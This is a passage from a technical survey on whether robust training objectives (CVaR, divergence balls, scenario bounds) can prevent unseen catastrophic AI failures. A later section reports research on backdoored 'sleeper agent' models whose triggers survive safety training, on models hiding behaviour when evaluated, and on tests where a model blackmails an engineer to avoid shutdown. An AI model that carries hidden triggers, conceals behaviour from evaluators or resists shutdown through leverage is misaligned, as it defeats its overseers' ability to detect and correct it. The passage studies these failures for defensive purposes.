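The situation is worse when the loss has no upper limit. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the loss raised to some power between 1 and 2 has a bounded average. It bounds how far the trained model's true CVaR can exceed the best achievable one, and the bound contains a factor of 1/α. It also proves a matching lower bound, so no training method can remove this factor without stronger assumptions. Even when one model is clearly the best under P, a single extreme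 observation can make CVaR training choose another. The probability of this falls as n grows, but only as a power of n.

Earlier guarantees had the same weakness at small α. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) shows that, for convex losses between 0 and 1, one pass of gradient descent comes close to the best possible CVaR. The error bound scales as 1/(α√n), so with n = 10,000 and α = 0.01 it is about 1 or more, the full range of the loss.

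A developer would need ten million interactions to get an effective tail sample of 100 at α = 10⁻⁵. F would occur about 100 times among them, so a sample large enough to make CVaR at F's own level a reliable objective would already contain F.

### What minimising the maximum guarantees

An objective that has collapsed to the maximum training loss still has some value. If that maximum is 1, a developer may want to know how often the loss on new cases will exceed 1. For convex problems, the developer can answer this with the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control engineering.

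Minimizing the maximum training loss means choosing parameters θ and a number t so that t is as small as possible and no training loss exceeds t. If the loss is convex in θ for every case, at most k of the cases determine the solution, where k is the number of decision variables (the model's parameters plus t). With a single parameter, for example, each case gives a convex curve of loss against θ. The lowest point of the upper envelope of these curves is usually where two of them cross, and removing any of the other curves doesn't move it.

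Now add a fresh case to the n training cases and solve the problem for all n + 1. The fresh loss can exceed the original t only if the fresh case is one of the k or fewer that determine the new solution. Each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the fresh one. The probability that a fresh loss exceeds the minimised maximum is therefore at most

k/(n + 1)

This assumes that the solution is unique or that a fixed rule breaks ties. For a model with no adjustable parameters, k is 1 and the bound is 1/(n + 1), which is also the bound for a finished model tested on new data. Unlike that bound, the scenario bound applies to the training data, because convexity limits how closely a model with few parameters can fit them.

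For a convex model with ten parameters trained on 10,000 interactions, k is 11 and the bound is about 0.0011. This bound applies to the average over possible training samples. A stricter bound of about 0.0017 holds with 95% confidence for the developer's particular sample.

In ten million uses, a probability of 0.0011 corresponds to up to 11,000 losses above the training maximum. Like the 1/(n + 1) limit, the bound doesn't restrict the size of those losses, so a model can satisfy it whether it handles F safely or fails catastrophically on it.

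The bound is not useful for large neural networks. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, and k is usually far larger than n, which would put the bound above 1. Such a model may also fit every training example, in which case its maximum training loss is close to 0 regardless of what it does on new cases.

### Checks for a collapsed objective

A developer can detect collapse to the maximum training loss with a few calculations. But an objective that passes these checks still gives F no weight if it only reweights the sample.

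For CVaR, the first step is to compute αn, where n is the batch size if the code computes the worst case within batches. When training runs on several processors, each may compute the worst case over its own share of the batch, and n is then the size of that share. The objective is the maximum loss if αn is 1 or less, and the average of the three largest losses if αn is 3. For a divergence ball, the developer should check whether the code includes a factor of ½ in the divergence, then compare the radius with ln n for KL or n − 1 for chi-squared.

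This arithmetic misses ties, so it helps to check the losses too. If the objective equals the largest training loss, it has collapsed for that model. Another sign is that its value stays the same when the developer cuts α by a factor of ten or doubles the radius with the model held fixed. With 0-or-1 grades and a 5% failure rate, CVaR at α = 0.01 shows both signs even though αn is 100. The developer would then need finer grades or a larger α.

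When an objective has not fully collapsed, the worst-case weights show how close it is. A useful summary is

1 / Σ qᵢ²

which equals m when the weight is spread evenly over m examples. Equal weights on the whole sample give n, and a full collapse without ties gives 1. For the worst case of a chi-squared ball, this number is at least n/(1 + r), so a radius of 99 on 10,000 examples guarantees an effective number of at least 100.

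Some training code keeps a running threshold instead of computing the weights, and it updates the model only when a loss exceeds that threshold. *Noisy Linear Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for CV@R Statistical Learning* (Kalogerias, 2021) analyses this method. With this method, the developer can count updates. The threshold settles where about a fraction α of the draws exceed it, and the code multiplies each update by 1/α. With α = 10⁻⁵ and repeated draws from 10,000 interactions, the model would learn from about one draw in 100,000, or once in ten passes through the data, and each update would be 100,000 times its normal size.

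## Divergence balls that can put weight on unseen cases

Some f-divergence balls can give probability to an unseen failure such as F if the developer has included it in the event set. The most common ones, the KL and Pearson chi-squared balls, contain no distribution with cases from outside the sample, and some accounts of DRO wrongly extend this to all f-divergence balls.

### The growth constant

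For an unseen case, the term P(z) · f(Q(z)/P(z)) in an f-divergence has a zero in the denominator. To find a sensible value for it, give the case a tiny reference probability ε and let ε shrink to 0. If Q gives the case probability q, the term is ε · f(q/ε). Writing t for q/ε turns this into q · f(t)/t, and t grows without limit as ε shrinks. The term therefore tends to q · f∞, where

f∞ = the limit of f(t)/t as t grows

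This *growth constant* is the divergence added by each unit of probability on unseen cases. For KL, f(t)/t is ln t, which has no upper limit, so even a probability of one in a billion on an unseen case makes the divergence infinite. When f∞ is finite, a ball of any positive radius contains distributions that put some probability on unseen cases.

Scaling down all the observed examples equally frees up a probability p for unseen cases with the smallest possible divergence, f(1 − p) + p · f∞. Setting this equal to r gives the most probability that the ball can put on unseen cases, shown in the last column of the table.

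| Divergence of Q from the reference | f(t) | f∞ | Most probability on unseen cases at radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t ln t | infinite | 0 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | infinite | 0 |
| J-divergence (the two orders of KL added) | (t − 1) ln t | infinite | 0 |
| Likelihood, or Burg | −ln t + t − 1 | 1 | 1 − e⁻ʳ |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | ½ | r, up to r = 1 |
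| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | r − r²/4, up to r = 2 |
| Neyman chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | r/(1 + r) |

For small r, the last four limits are all close to r, so a radius of 0.0003 allows about 0.0003 of unseen probability under any of these four divergences.

When comparing papers, only whether f∞ is finite matters, because its value depends on how each paper writes f. For example, some papers write the likelihood divergence with f(t) = −ln t, which gives f∞ = 0. This choice does not change the ball, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence between two probability distributions.

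### Full balls, restricted balls and confusing names

A ball can exclude F even if its divergence has a finite growth constant. Kuhn and colleagues recount that Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced a *restricted* ball in 2013, which excludes every distribution that gives probability to a case outside the reference's support. The *full* ball has no such condition. The two balls are identical for KL and Pearson chi-squared. For the other four divergences, the restricted ball leaves out the distributions that a developer worried about F needs.

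The dual formula, a minimum over two numbers c and λ, shows the difference. For the restricted ball, it contains only the recorded losses. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) prove that the full ball has the same dual with one more constraint:

L − c ≤ f∞ · λ

Here L is the model's highest loss on any case in the event set, observed or not. Training code that never computes or bounds L is using the restricted ball.

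The names of the divergences are less reliable, because papers can use the same name for different divergences. KL(Q‖P), with the reference P second, gives a ball that only reweights observed cases, while KL(P‖Q) gives the *likelihood ball*, which can include unseen cases. Liu and colleagues call the second one simply KL. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan call the Neyman version the chi-squared distance and Pearson's version the "modified" chi-squared distance.

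A developer can use the worst-case weights to tell which KL order a ball uses. In a KL ball, an example with loss ℓᵢ has weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). In a likelihood ball, its weight is proportional to 1/(c − ℓᵢ), where c is greater than every recorded loss.

### Only the costliest case can enter

Love and Bayraksan say a case *pops* when it has zero reference probability but positive probability in the worst-case distribution. They prove that only the highest-loss case in the event set can pop. Each unit of probability placed on an unseen case adds the same amount to the divergence, so the expected loss rises most when all the unseen probability goes to the case with the highest loss. Adding probability to an observed case never increases the divergence by more than adding it to an unseen one, so if an observed case has the highest loss, the extra probability can go there instead.

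Suppose a developer lists F, with loss 100, and another unseen failure with loss 99. The objective depends on F alone until training brings F's loss below 99, and then the weight jumps to the other failure. The objective would be the same if the developer had listed a thousand unseen failures with loss 100 instead of only F.

Love and Bayraksan demonstrate popping on a small electricity problem in which a planner chooses the capacity of two generators before knowing the demand or whether the generators will be available. They drew six scenarios from a standard test problem and treated five as observed once each and the costliest as unobserved. With a likelihood ball of radius 1.107, the worst-case distribution gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 0.627, more than the five observed scenarios together. The limit in the table, 1 − e⁻ʳ, is 0.669 at this radius. The probability is below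 the limit because the worst-case distribution also shifts weight among the observed scenarios, which uses up part of the radius.

The radius is this large because there are so few observations. A standard approximation for a 95% confidence region sets the radius to a percentile of the chi-squared distribution, here 11.07, divided by twice the number of observations.

They recommend a divergence that allows popping when the scenarios mix recorded data with cases that experts consider important, and one that does not when the scenarios come only from observation and the developer has little theoretical understanding of the problem. The first recommendation applies to F if, for example, a safety team has described F but never recorded it.

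### The worst case in two parts

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for losses between 0 and L. The worst-case expected loss over a full ball is the largest possible value of

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ + p_s · L

where the example weights qᵢ and the unseen probability p_s add up to 1 and satisfy

(1/n) Σ f(n qᵢ) + p_s · f∞ ≤ r

The worst case combines a reweighting of the recorded data, as in an ordinary ball, with a single point mass on the highest loss anywhere in the event set. The number of unseen cases, their plausibility and their resemblance to the data have no effect on the result.

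### The likelihood ball and the zero-failure bound

For the likelihood ball, the limit on p_s follows from a short calculation. The divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = −(1/n) Σ ln(n qᵢ)

An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of the n qᵢ is 1 − p_s. The divergence is therefore at least −ln(1 − p_s). Since it cannot exceed r,

p_s ≤ 1 − e⁻ʳ

Setting r = ln(1/δ)/n gives e⁻ʳ = δ^(1/n), so the limit becomes 1 − δ^(1/n), which is also the upper bound on a failure's probability after n clean interactions. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the radius and the limit are both about 0.0003.

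The likelihood ball contains every distribution that gives the observed sample at least e⁻ʳⁿ times the highest probability any distribution could give it. At this radius, that factor is δ. Moving probability p from the recorded cases to F multiplies the probability of the sample by (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest allowed p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. The zero-failure bound comes from the same equation, so the two agree.

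### What the ball does in the worked example

Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 recorded interactions have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, so the average is 0.05. The developer includes F, with loss 100, in the event set. When the unseen case has positive weight, solving for the worst-case distribution of the likelihood ball gives

worst-case expected loss = L − e⁻ʳ · G

where G is the geometric mean of the n gaps L − ℓᵢ. Here this is 0.080. The recorded interactions contribute about 0.05 and F contributes 3 × 10⁻⁴ · 100 = 0.03. F's true contribution is 0.001, so the ball overstates it thirtyfold.

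The second model, which handles F safely, has no loss above 1 anywhere, so nothing pops and its worst-case expected loss is 0.056.

| Objective | Current model | Model that is safe on F |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Restricted likelihood ball, r = 0.0003 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Full likelihood ball, r = 0.0003 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| True expected loss | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Of the three training objectives, only the full ball favours the safer model. It has about the same effect on training as adding three copies of F to the 10,000 recorded interactions, since 3/10,003 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴.

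The overstatement matters when preventing F worsens performance on other cases. If a safeguard removed F but raised the average loss on everything else from 0.05 to 0.06, the worst-case value would fall from 0.080 to about 0.066. Training would then adopt the safeguard, even though the true expected loss would rise from 0.051 to 0.060. A smaller radius would reduce the overstatement, but the clean sample provides no basis for choosing one.

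The ball can also leave out moderately severe failures. At a small radius, spreading extra weight over the 500 interactions with loss 1 raises the expected loss while using little of the allowed divergence. An unseen case gets weight only if its loss is high enough, which in this sample means above about 9.6. An unseen failure with a loss of 5, five times worse than anything recorded, would get none. The threshold grows roughly with the square root of n, so with a million interactions and the same mix of losses it would be about 90.

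A total variation ball has no such threshold, because adding weight to an unseen case uses as much of the radius as adding it to an observed one. Its worst-case distribution moves probability r to the largest loss in the event set, even if that loss is only slightly above the recorded maximum. This makes it the better of the two for a developer with a credible list of moderately severe unseen failures.

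### The cost of ignoring distance and plausibility

In all these balls, putting probability on F increases the divergence as much as putting it on any other unseen case, however far-fetched. If the event set also contained a nearly impossible conversation with a loss of 1,000, all the unseen probability would go to that conversation, which would add 0.3 to the objective, and F would add nothing. The developer's choice of which cases to list therefore influences training more than the 10,000 interactions do.

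The loss must also have an upper limit, which the standard loss for classifiers lacks. If the event set contains cases with arbitrarily large losses, the worst-case value is infinite at every positive radius, so the developer has to cap the loss before training.

The main practical difficulty is computing L. With a list of 20 named failures, the developer can evaluate the model on each one and take the maximum. For a chat model whose event set is every possible conversation, finding L means searching for the input on which the model behaves worst, and repeating that search as training changes the model.

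That search does nearly all the work. In the worked example, the worst-case value is almost the same as

e⁻ʳ · (average loss) + (1 − e⁻ʳ) · L

Love and Bayraksan describe a divergence whose worst case is exactly this kind of mixture of the average and the maximum. Training on a likelihood ball is thus close to ordinary training plus 0.0003 times the worst loss the search finds. If the search misses F and returns a case with loss 5, the ball gives the same value as its restricted version.

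### When the worst case bounds the true expected loss

A developer may also want the worst-case value to be a reliable upper bound on the model's true expected loss. Liu and colleagues require that, whatever the true distribution, the probability that any available model's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case value fall at least as fast as e⁻ʳⁿ as n grows.

They prove that no estimate capped at the largest observed loss can meet this standard, even for a single model fixed in advance. This rules out CVaR on the sample and every restricted ball, including one large enough to reach the maximum training loss. Suppose a model has a low loss on everything except one failure with probability p. A sample of size n misses the failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the estimate is then below the true expected loss. This probability shrinks as n grows, but no fixed rate holds for all distributions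 because p can be arbitrarily small.

The full likelihood ball meets the standard when the event set is finite. Liu and colleagues also show that any closed and convex ambiguity set that meets the standard must contain this ball.

The guarantee is about large samples, and at a practical sample size it requires a much bigger radius than the zero-failure bound does. For K possible cases, the probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball is at most (n + 1)ᴷ · e⁻ʳⁿ. With only ten kinds of case and 10,000 interactions, r must be about 0.0095 to bring this below 5%. At that radius, F could contribute up to 0.95 to the worst-case value, almost a thousand times its true contribution. The chi-squared approximation behind the electricity example gives a smaller radius, about 0.00085. But it is reliable only if every kind of case is reasonably common in the sample, and the expected number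 of F's is 0.1.

The guarantee can fail even for the full likelihood ball when there are infinitely many possible cases. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which the cases are numbers between −1 and 1, all equally likely, and the loss varies continuously. For any radius, they can choose the losses so that some model's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case expected loss over the ball with probability 1, regardless of the sample size.

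The worst-case value can fall below the true average loss when a flexible model memorises its training data. Suppose the model's loss is near 0 on every recorded case, averages 0.5 over all possible cases and never exceeds 1. A distribution in the ball of radius r can put at most 1 − e⁻ʳ of its probability on unseen cases, so the worst-case value is at most about 1 − e⁻ʳ. That is below 0.5 whenever r is less than ln 2, or about 0.69, which is more than two thousand times the radius in the worked example. The paper repairs the guarantee by combining the likelihood ball with small movements of the data, of the kind Wasserstein balls allow.

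### Small, known event sets

Likelihood balls work best when the event set is a short list and the developer can compute the loss for every item on it. Classification often meets both conditions. A model that sorts patients into healthy, flu and sepsis gives each patient a probability for all three, so the developer can compute what the loss would be if the true answer were sepsis, even when no similar patient in the data had sepsis.

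Löhr and colleagues build a separate likelihood ball over the classes for each new input. They compare the input with its 200 nearest training examples, using the internal features of a trained network, and give each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for closer ones. The total weight e is the amount of evidence near the input, and each class's share of it is the local estimate p̂. The ball contains every distribution p over the classes with

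KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/e

They write α for the plausibility level δ, and this α is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR. The radius has the same form as the zero-failure radius, with e in place of n. A class missing among the neighbours can therefore have probability up to 1 − δ^(1/e). At δ = 0.95, the value they use for most experiments, this bound is about 0.0005 when e is 100, 0.05 when e is 1 and 0.40 when e is 0.1. The ball grows as inputs become less like the training data.

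The method then chooses the prediction or action with the lowest worst-case loss over the ball, counting only losses above a threshold set using CVaR. This makes decisions more cautious without retraining the network.

Their driving task is close to the situation with F. A car can take a short road through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. Cars on the short road crash in about 27% of drives, but its expected reward is higher, at 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The planner has only a fixed dataset with k observations of each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50. With δ = 0.15, the upper bound on the crash probability of a cell with no recorded crash is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

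An agent that minimised CVaR using the observed crash rates drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash, because it estimated the risk as zero. The agent with the likelihood ball had a crash rate of 0% at every k. Here the event set has two outcomes, crash or no crash, and the planner knows the loss from a crash in advance.

The ball allows a high crash probability in any cell that the data rarely cover, whether or not the cell is dangerous, so it would also steer the car away from a safe but unfamiliar road. The method therefore needs plenty of data on the detour. Each ordinary cell has 1,000 clean observations, and the ball still allows a crash probability of 0.0019 in each, or 0.046 over the 25 cells of the detour. With far fewer observations, the detour would look dangerous too.

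In a simulated triage task, Löhr and colleagues removed 95% of the septic patients with unusual symptoms from the training data, leaving about six. Sending a septic patient home carried a loss of 20, and sending a healthy one to intensive care carried a loss of 8. Their method had a CVaR of 6.7, compared with 10.2 for a model that relied on its estimated probabilities. Sending everyone to intensive care would have given a CVaR of 8, so the improvement did not come from blanket caution.

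These results depend on the network giving similar patients similar features, and the method has no formal guarantee that its balls contain the true probabilities. A fourth illness not on the list would still have probability zero.

The approach is harder to apply to a chat model. A developer could sort replies into an acceptable class and 19 classes of unsafe behaviour, and the likelihood ball would then limit the probability of each class missing from the sample. These limits would help the developer decide whether to release the model. But the developer can't compute a gradient from a class label such as "helps with a cyberattack". To train against a missing class, the developer needs at least one prompt and reply that belong to it.

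## Whether training on observed losses also prevents unseen failures

An objective that only reweights recorded cases gives F no weight, but training on it can still change the model's behaviour on F, because the same parameters θ control its behaviour on every case.

For a small training step, calculus gives the size of this side effect. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on recorded case i, g_F for the gradient of the loss on F, and η for the step size. A step with example weights qᵢ changes the loss on F by about

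−η Σ qᵢ (gᵢ · g_F)

The inner product gᵢ · g_F is positive when the parameter changes that help on case i also help on F, zero when they don't affect F, and negative when they hurt performance on F. DRO changes only the weights qᵢ, so if every inner product is zero, no choice of weights affects F.

### Reasons to expect carry-over

Serious failures often have the same causes as minor ones. An AI agent that would wipe a customer database without asking probably also deletes smaller things without asking, and some of those deletions are likely to appear in 10,000 interactions. Training the agent to ask before it deletes a folder may also stop it from wiping the database. Near misses can also be common enough to learn from. If 100 of the 10,000 interactions are near misses, CVaR at level 0.01 can train on all of them.

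Training on observed losses can prevent unseen failures only if the loss separates near misses from ordinary cases. A judge that gives 1 to a catastrophe and 0 to everything else scores near misses the same as ordinary cases. If the judge instead gives 1 to every error, large or small, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has no advantage over minimizing the average loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that with such 0-or-1 losses, the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball that only reweights the data ranks models in the same order as the average loss, as long as the worst-case value stays below 1. All errors have the same loss, so the worst case raises their weights equally and depends only on how many there are. In a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2, for example, error rates of 5% and 6% give worst-case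 values of about 0.147 and 0.166.

The same paper shows that DRO with a graded loss behaves like average-loss training with a steeper loss. This doesn't help much if the developer ultimately cares only about the error rate. If the developer cares about the graded loss itself, for instance because it measures severity, the steeper loss can make the model more robust, but outliers in the data can then have a large influence.

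Putting extra weight on hard examples can also lead a model to rely on features that predict the right answer more generally. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated data with "core" features, which reflect the right answer in every example, and "spurious" features, which agree with it in only 90%. When they gave the other 10% more weight, small models came to rely mainly on the core features. Such models should also do better on new kinds of cases where the spurious features are misleading.

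### An example with two features

Suppose an AI agent decides how strongly to seek confirmation before it acts. Its score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is the amount of data the action would delete and x₂ is the strength of any hidden instruction in a document the agent has read. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the right score. The 10,000 recorded interactions contain no hidden instructions, so x₂ is always 0. They consist of:

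- 9,900 deletions of temporary files, with x₁ = 0.1 and a right score of 0
- 100 near misses, with x₁ = 1 and a right score of 1

Now consider three possible failures that are not in the sample:

- **Database:** the agent deletes a customer database. Here x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0 and the right score is 10.
- **Hidden instruction:** a document tells the agent to email confidential files to a stranger. Here x₁ = 0, x₂ = 10 and the right score is 10.
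- **Stolen laptop:** the agent has to wipe a stolen laptop at once, and waiting for confirmation is the disaster. Here x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0 and the right score is 0.

With both parameters at 0 before training, the loss is 100 on the database and hidden-instruction cases, but no recorded loss exceeds 1. Average-loss training moves θ₁ to about 0.50, a compromise between the many temporary files and the few near misses. CVaR at level 0.1 can give the near misses up to a tenth of the total weight instead of a hundredth, which moves θ₁ to about 0.91, where all recorded losses are equal.

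| | Average-loss training | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded loss | 0.0050 | 0.0083 |
| Largest recorded loss | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| Loss on the database | 25 | 0.8 |
| Loss on the hidden instruction | 100 | 100 |
| Loss on the stolen laptop | 25 | 83 |

Reweighting nearly fixes the database failure, because both that failure and the near misses depend on x₁. It has no effect on the hidden-instruction failure. The gradient of a recorded loss with respect to θ₂ is a multiple of x₂, which is 0 in every recorded case, so θ₂ never moves from its starting value. Using a smaller α or minimising the maximum training loss gives the same result.

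The agent does worse in the stolen laptop case, because the training pushes it to ask for more confirmation when it should ask for less. The recorded losses are the same whichever of the three is the real F, so the developer can't tell from them whether reweighting has helped.

### Failures with a trigger of their own

Researchers can plant failures like the hidden instruction by training a model to behave normally unless a certain trigger appears in the input. They then test whether later training removes the hidden behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known case, the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues. Their planted behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and even adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their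 triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning rely on explicit examples of bad behaviour. It proposes removing information a model could use to tell deployment from testing, which would disable any trigger that works by signalling deployment. The effect varied between models, and in some the bad behaviour returned under stronger pressure.

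Removing one planted behaviour can also remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmless behaviours in language models, such as switching to French or writing only in capitals. Each behaviour had its own trigger of three unusual words. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger and tested whether the other seven still worked.

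In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one. But two behaviours that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived training against the others. A control run on ordinary text without any triggers left the planted behaviours intact. This run is the closest match to a developer whose data never contain the trigger.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each round of training changed the model's internal activations on text containing a given trigger. Removal carried over when these changes were close to the changes from training against that trigger directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the share of triggers that still worked was 0.88 to 0.95.

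Similar internal changes play the role of the shared feature x₁ in the linear example. But a developer can compute the distance only for a trigger they already have. All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. The paper acknowledges that the training may carry over less to triggers of other lengths or forms.

### Models that fit every training example

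Reweighting made a difference in the linear example because the agent could not get every recorded case right, but large neural networks often can. If a model has loss 0 on every recorded case, its average loss, its CVaR and its worst-case expected loss over any ball of reweightings are all 0. All models that fit the data perfectly therefore score equally on these objectives, and the training procedure determines which one the developer gets.

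We can see this in the example by adding a feature x₃ that is 1 for temporary files and 0 for everything else. The agent can now fit all the data with θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and θ₃ = −0.1. Starting from zero, every gradient step adds multiples of the recorded inputs (0.1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) to the parameters. The example weights change only the size of those multiples. Only one combination of the two inputs gives the right score on both kinds of case, so average-loss training and CVaR training end at the same parameters if both reach zero loss. Both then fix the database failure, but the loss on the hidden instruction is still 100.

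Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that any method that reweights examples during training converges to the same linear model as minimizing the average loss, provided the loss is squared, the inputs are linearly independent, and the training loss goes to zero. They checked this with a 784-parameter linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) all converged to the same parameters.

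For very wide neural networks, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted model and the model trained on average loss provably shrinks to zero as the width grows. The standard classification loss never quite reaches zero, but linear models trained with it still approach the same classifier whatever the weights.

Penalising large parameter changes can make the weights matter again, but only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the model from fitting its data. In the six-image experiment, a penalty of 10 made a lasting difference but a penalty of 0.1 did not. The theory assumes linear or very wide models and long training, so it is only a guide to how ordinary networks behave.

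Experiments on ordinary networks show much the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The DRO objective was the highest average loss among four groups defined by hair colour and gender.

| Training on celebrity photographs | Worst-group accuracy, average loss | Worst-group accuracy, DRO |
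|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, nearly every image fitted | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the strong penalty, average accuracy was 93.5% for DRO and 95.8% for average-loss training. On a dataset of bird photographs, DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even under standard settings, so reweighting can have an effect in practice.

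The 2020 study with core and spurious features tested networks of different sizes on the same celebrity photographs. When the rare groups were given more weight, worst-group test error was 25.6% in the smallest network, which still made errors on its training data, and above 60% in larger networks with no training errors. According to the paper, a large model can use the spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions. In the simulation, replacing the spurious features with noise removed the disadvantage of large models.

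The rare groups in these experiments were present in the training data. If reweighting does little for cases that a model has trained on, there's even less reason to expect it to help with F. A developer can check the largest training loss. If it is close to 0, changing α or the radius is unlikely to change much on any case, seen or unseen. Strong penalties and early stopping restore the effect of the weights, but in the linear example they would still leave θ₂ where it started.

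### Carry-over from broader training data

In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so they suggest collecting more varied data or starting from a better pretrained model. Recent work on language models has changed the examples and the starting point more than the weights on the examples, and it gives the best evidence that safety training can carry over to situations not covered in training.

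Anthropic's tests for "agentic misalignment" place a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They hypothesize that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In the linear example, θ₂ keeps its starting value for a similar reason.

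Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests, all with acceptable behaviour, cut the rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit.

A smaller dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on it brought the same improvement on the original tests with 3 million tokens, about 28 times fewer than the largest set of test-like scenarios, and did better on the audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which a model rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

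Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, found similar carry-over in the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. The model wrote its own ethical dilemmas from a document describing the desired behaviour, then graded its own answers. All the training used single replies to a prompt, but the average rate of misaligned actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8% in the agentic misalignment tests, where the model acts over several steps. The score on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, fell only from 22.6 to 14.8.

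The grading method affected how well training carried over to other tests. In reinforcement learning, grading answers only against the general document raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than with no training. Grading them only against checklists for each dilemma lowered it to 16.1 but did not help on the agentic misalignment tests. Multiplying the two grades worked better than using either alone.

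Training against one failure can greatly reduce a related one without eliminating it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports how often the reasoning model QwQ gave in to a user's view under pressure. Training only on 90 examples of a different kind of deception reduced the rate from 66.6% to 7.4%, while training on 90 examples of this kind reduced it to 0.3%. That difference would matter a lot if the failure were catastrophic.

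*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) analyzes theoretically when training on trick questions carries over to safety prompts with unfamiliar wording. Its guarantee depends on the kind of variation that the training questions cover least. When that coverage is low, the training data guarantee nothing, though the model may still happen to do well. The linear example is the extreme case because its recorded interactions have no variation in x₂.

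These results make carry-over more plausible for F than the linear example alone would suggest, because language models use many of the same features in different situations. But in these tests, unlike with F, the models failed often before training and the researchers already knew which failures they wanted to reduce. The improvements also came from new and better examples, so they are not evidence that reweighting 10,000 existing interactions would do the same.

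### A held-out test for carry-over

A developer can test whether robust training also prevents unseen failures by withholding a known kind of failure from training. They choose a kind that the starting model often produces on suitable prompts, then remove every example of it from the training data and from any data used to choose α, the radius or the stopping point. They train one copy of the starting model on the average loss and another on the robust objective, then run both copies and the starting model on prompts that provoke the withheld failure.

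If the average-trained model and the robust model both have fewer unseen failures than the starting model, ordinary training also reduces those failures. The benefit of reweighting is the further difference between the two trained models. Without the average-trained model, a developer could easily credit distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with an improvement that ordinary training on the same data would have produced.

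The test also needs harmless prompts that resemble the missing failure, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. AgentHarm pairs its 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones that use the same tools. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the score on the harmless tasks was 76.6 before training and 76.7 after.

What the developer leaves out of training matters most. Rewording the training prompts tests only whether the model copes with new wording. A harder test leaves out a whole cause of failure, such as every case that involves a hidden instruction or a particular tool. The developer should repeat this for several causes and report the worst result, since an average could hide a failure like the fixed sentences that survived in the planted-behaviour experiments. The developer also needs tests that never influence training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios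 close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

The prompts have to provoke the failure often, or the test will need too many of them. A developer needs about 2,300 prompts per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting that F's rate had halved from 10⁻⁵ would take about 4.7 million ordinary interactions per model.

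Success on the missing kinds is evidence about F only if F resembles them. If the loss on F were equally likely to rank anywhere among the losses on five such kinds, it would have at most a 1/6 chance of being the highest, by the 1/(n + 1) limit for fresh losses. Even this weak guarantee is optimistic, because somebody has already noticed the five kinds. A failure with its own rare trigger is less likely to be noticed and less likely to share features with the training data.

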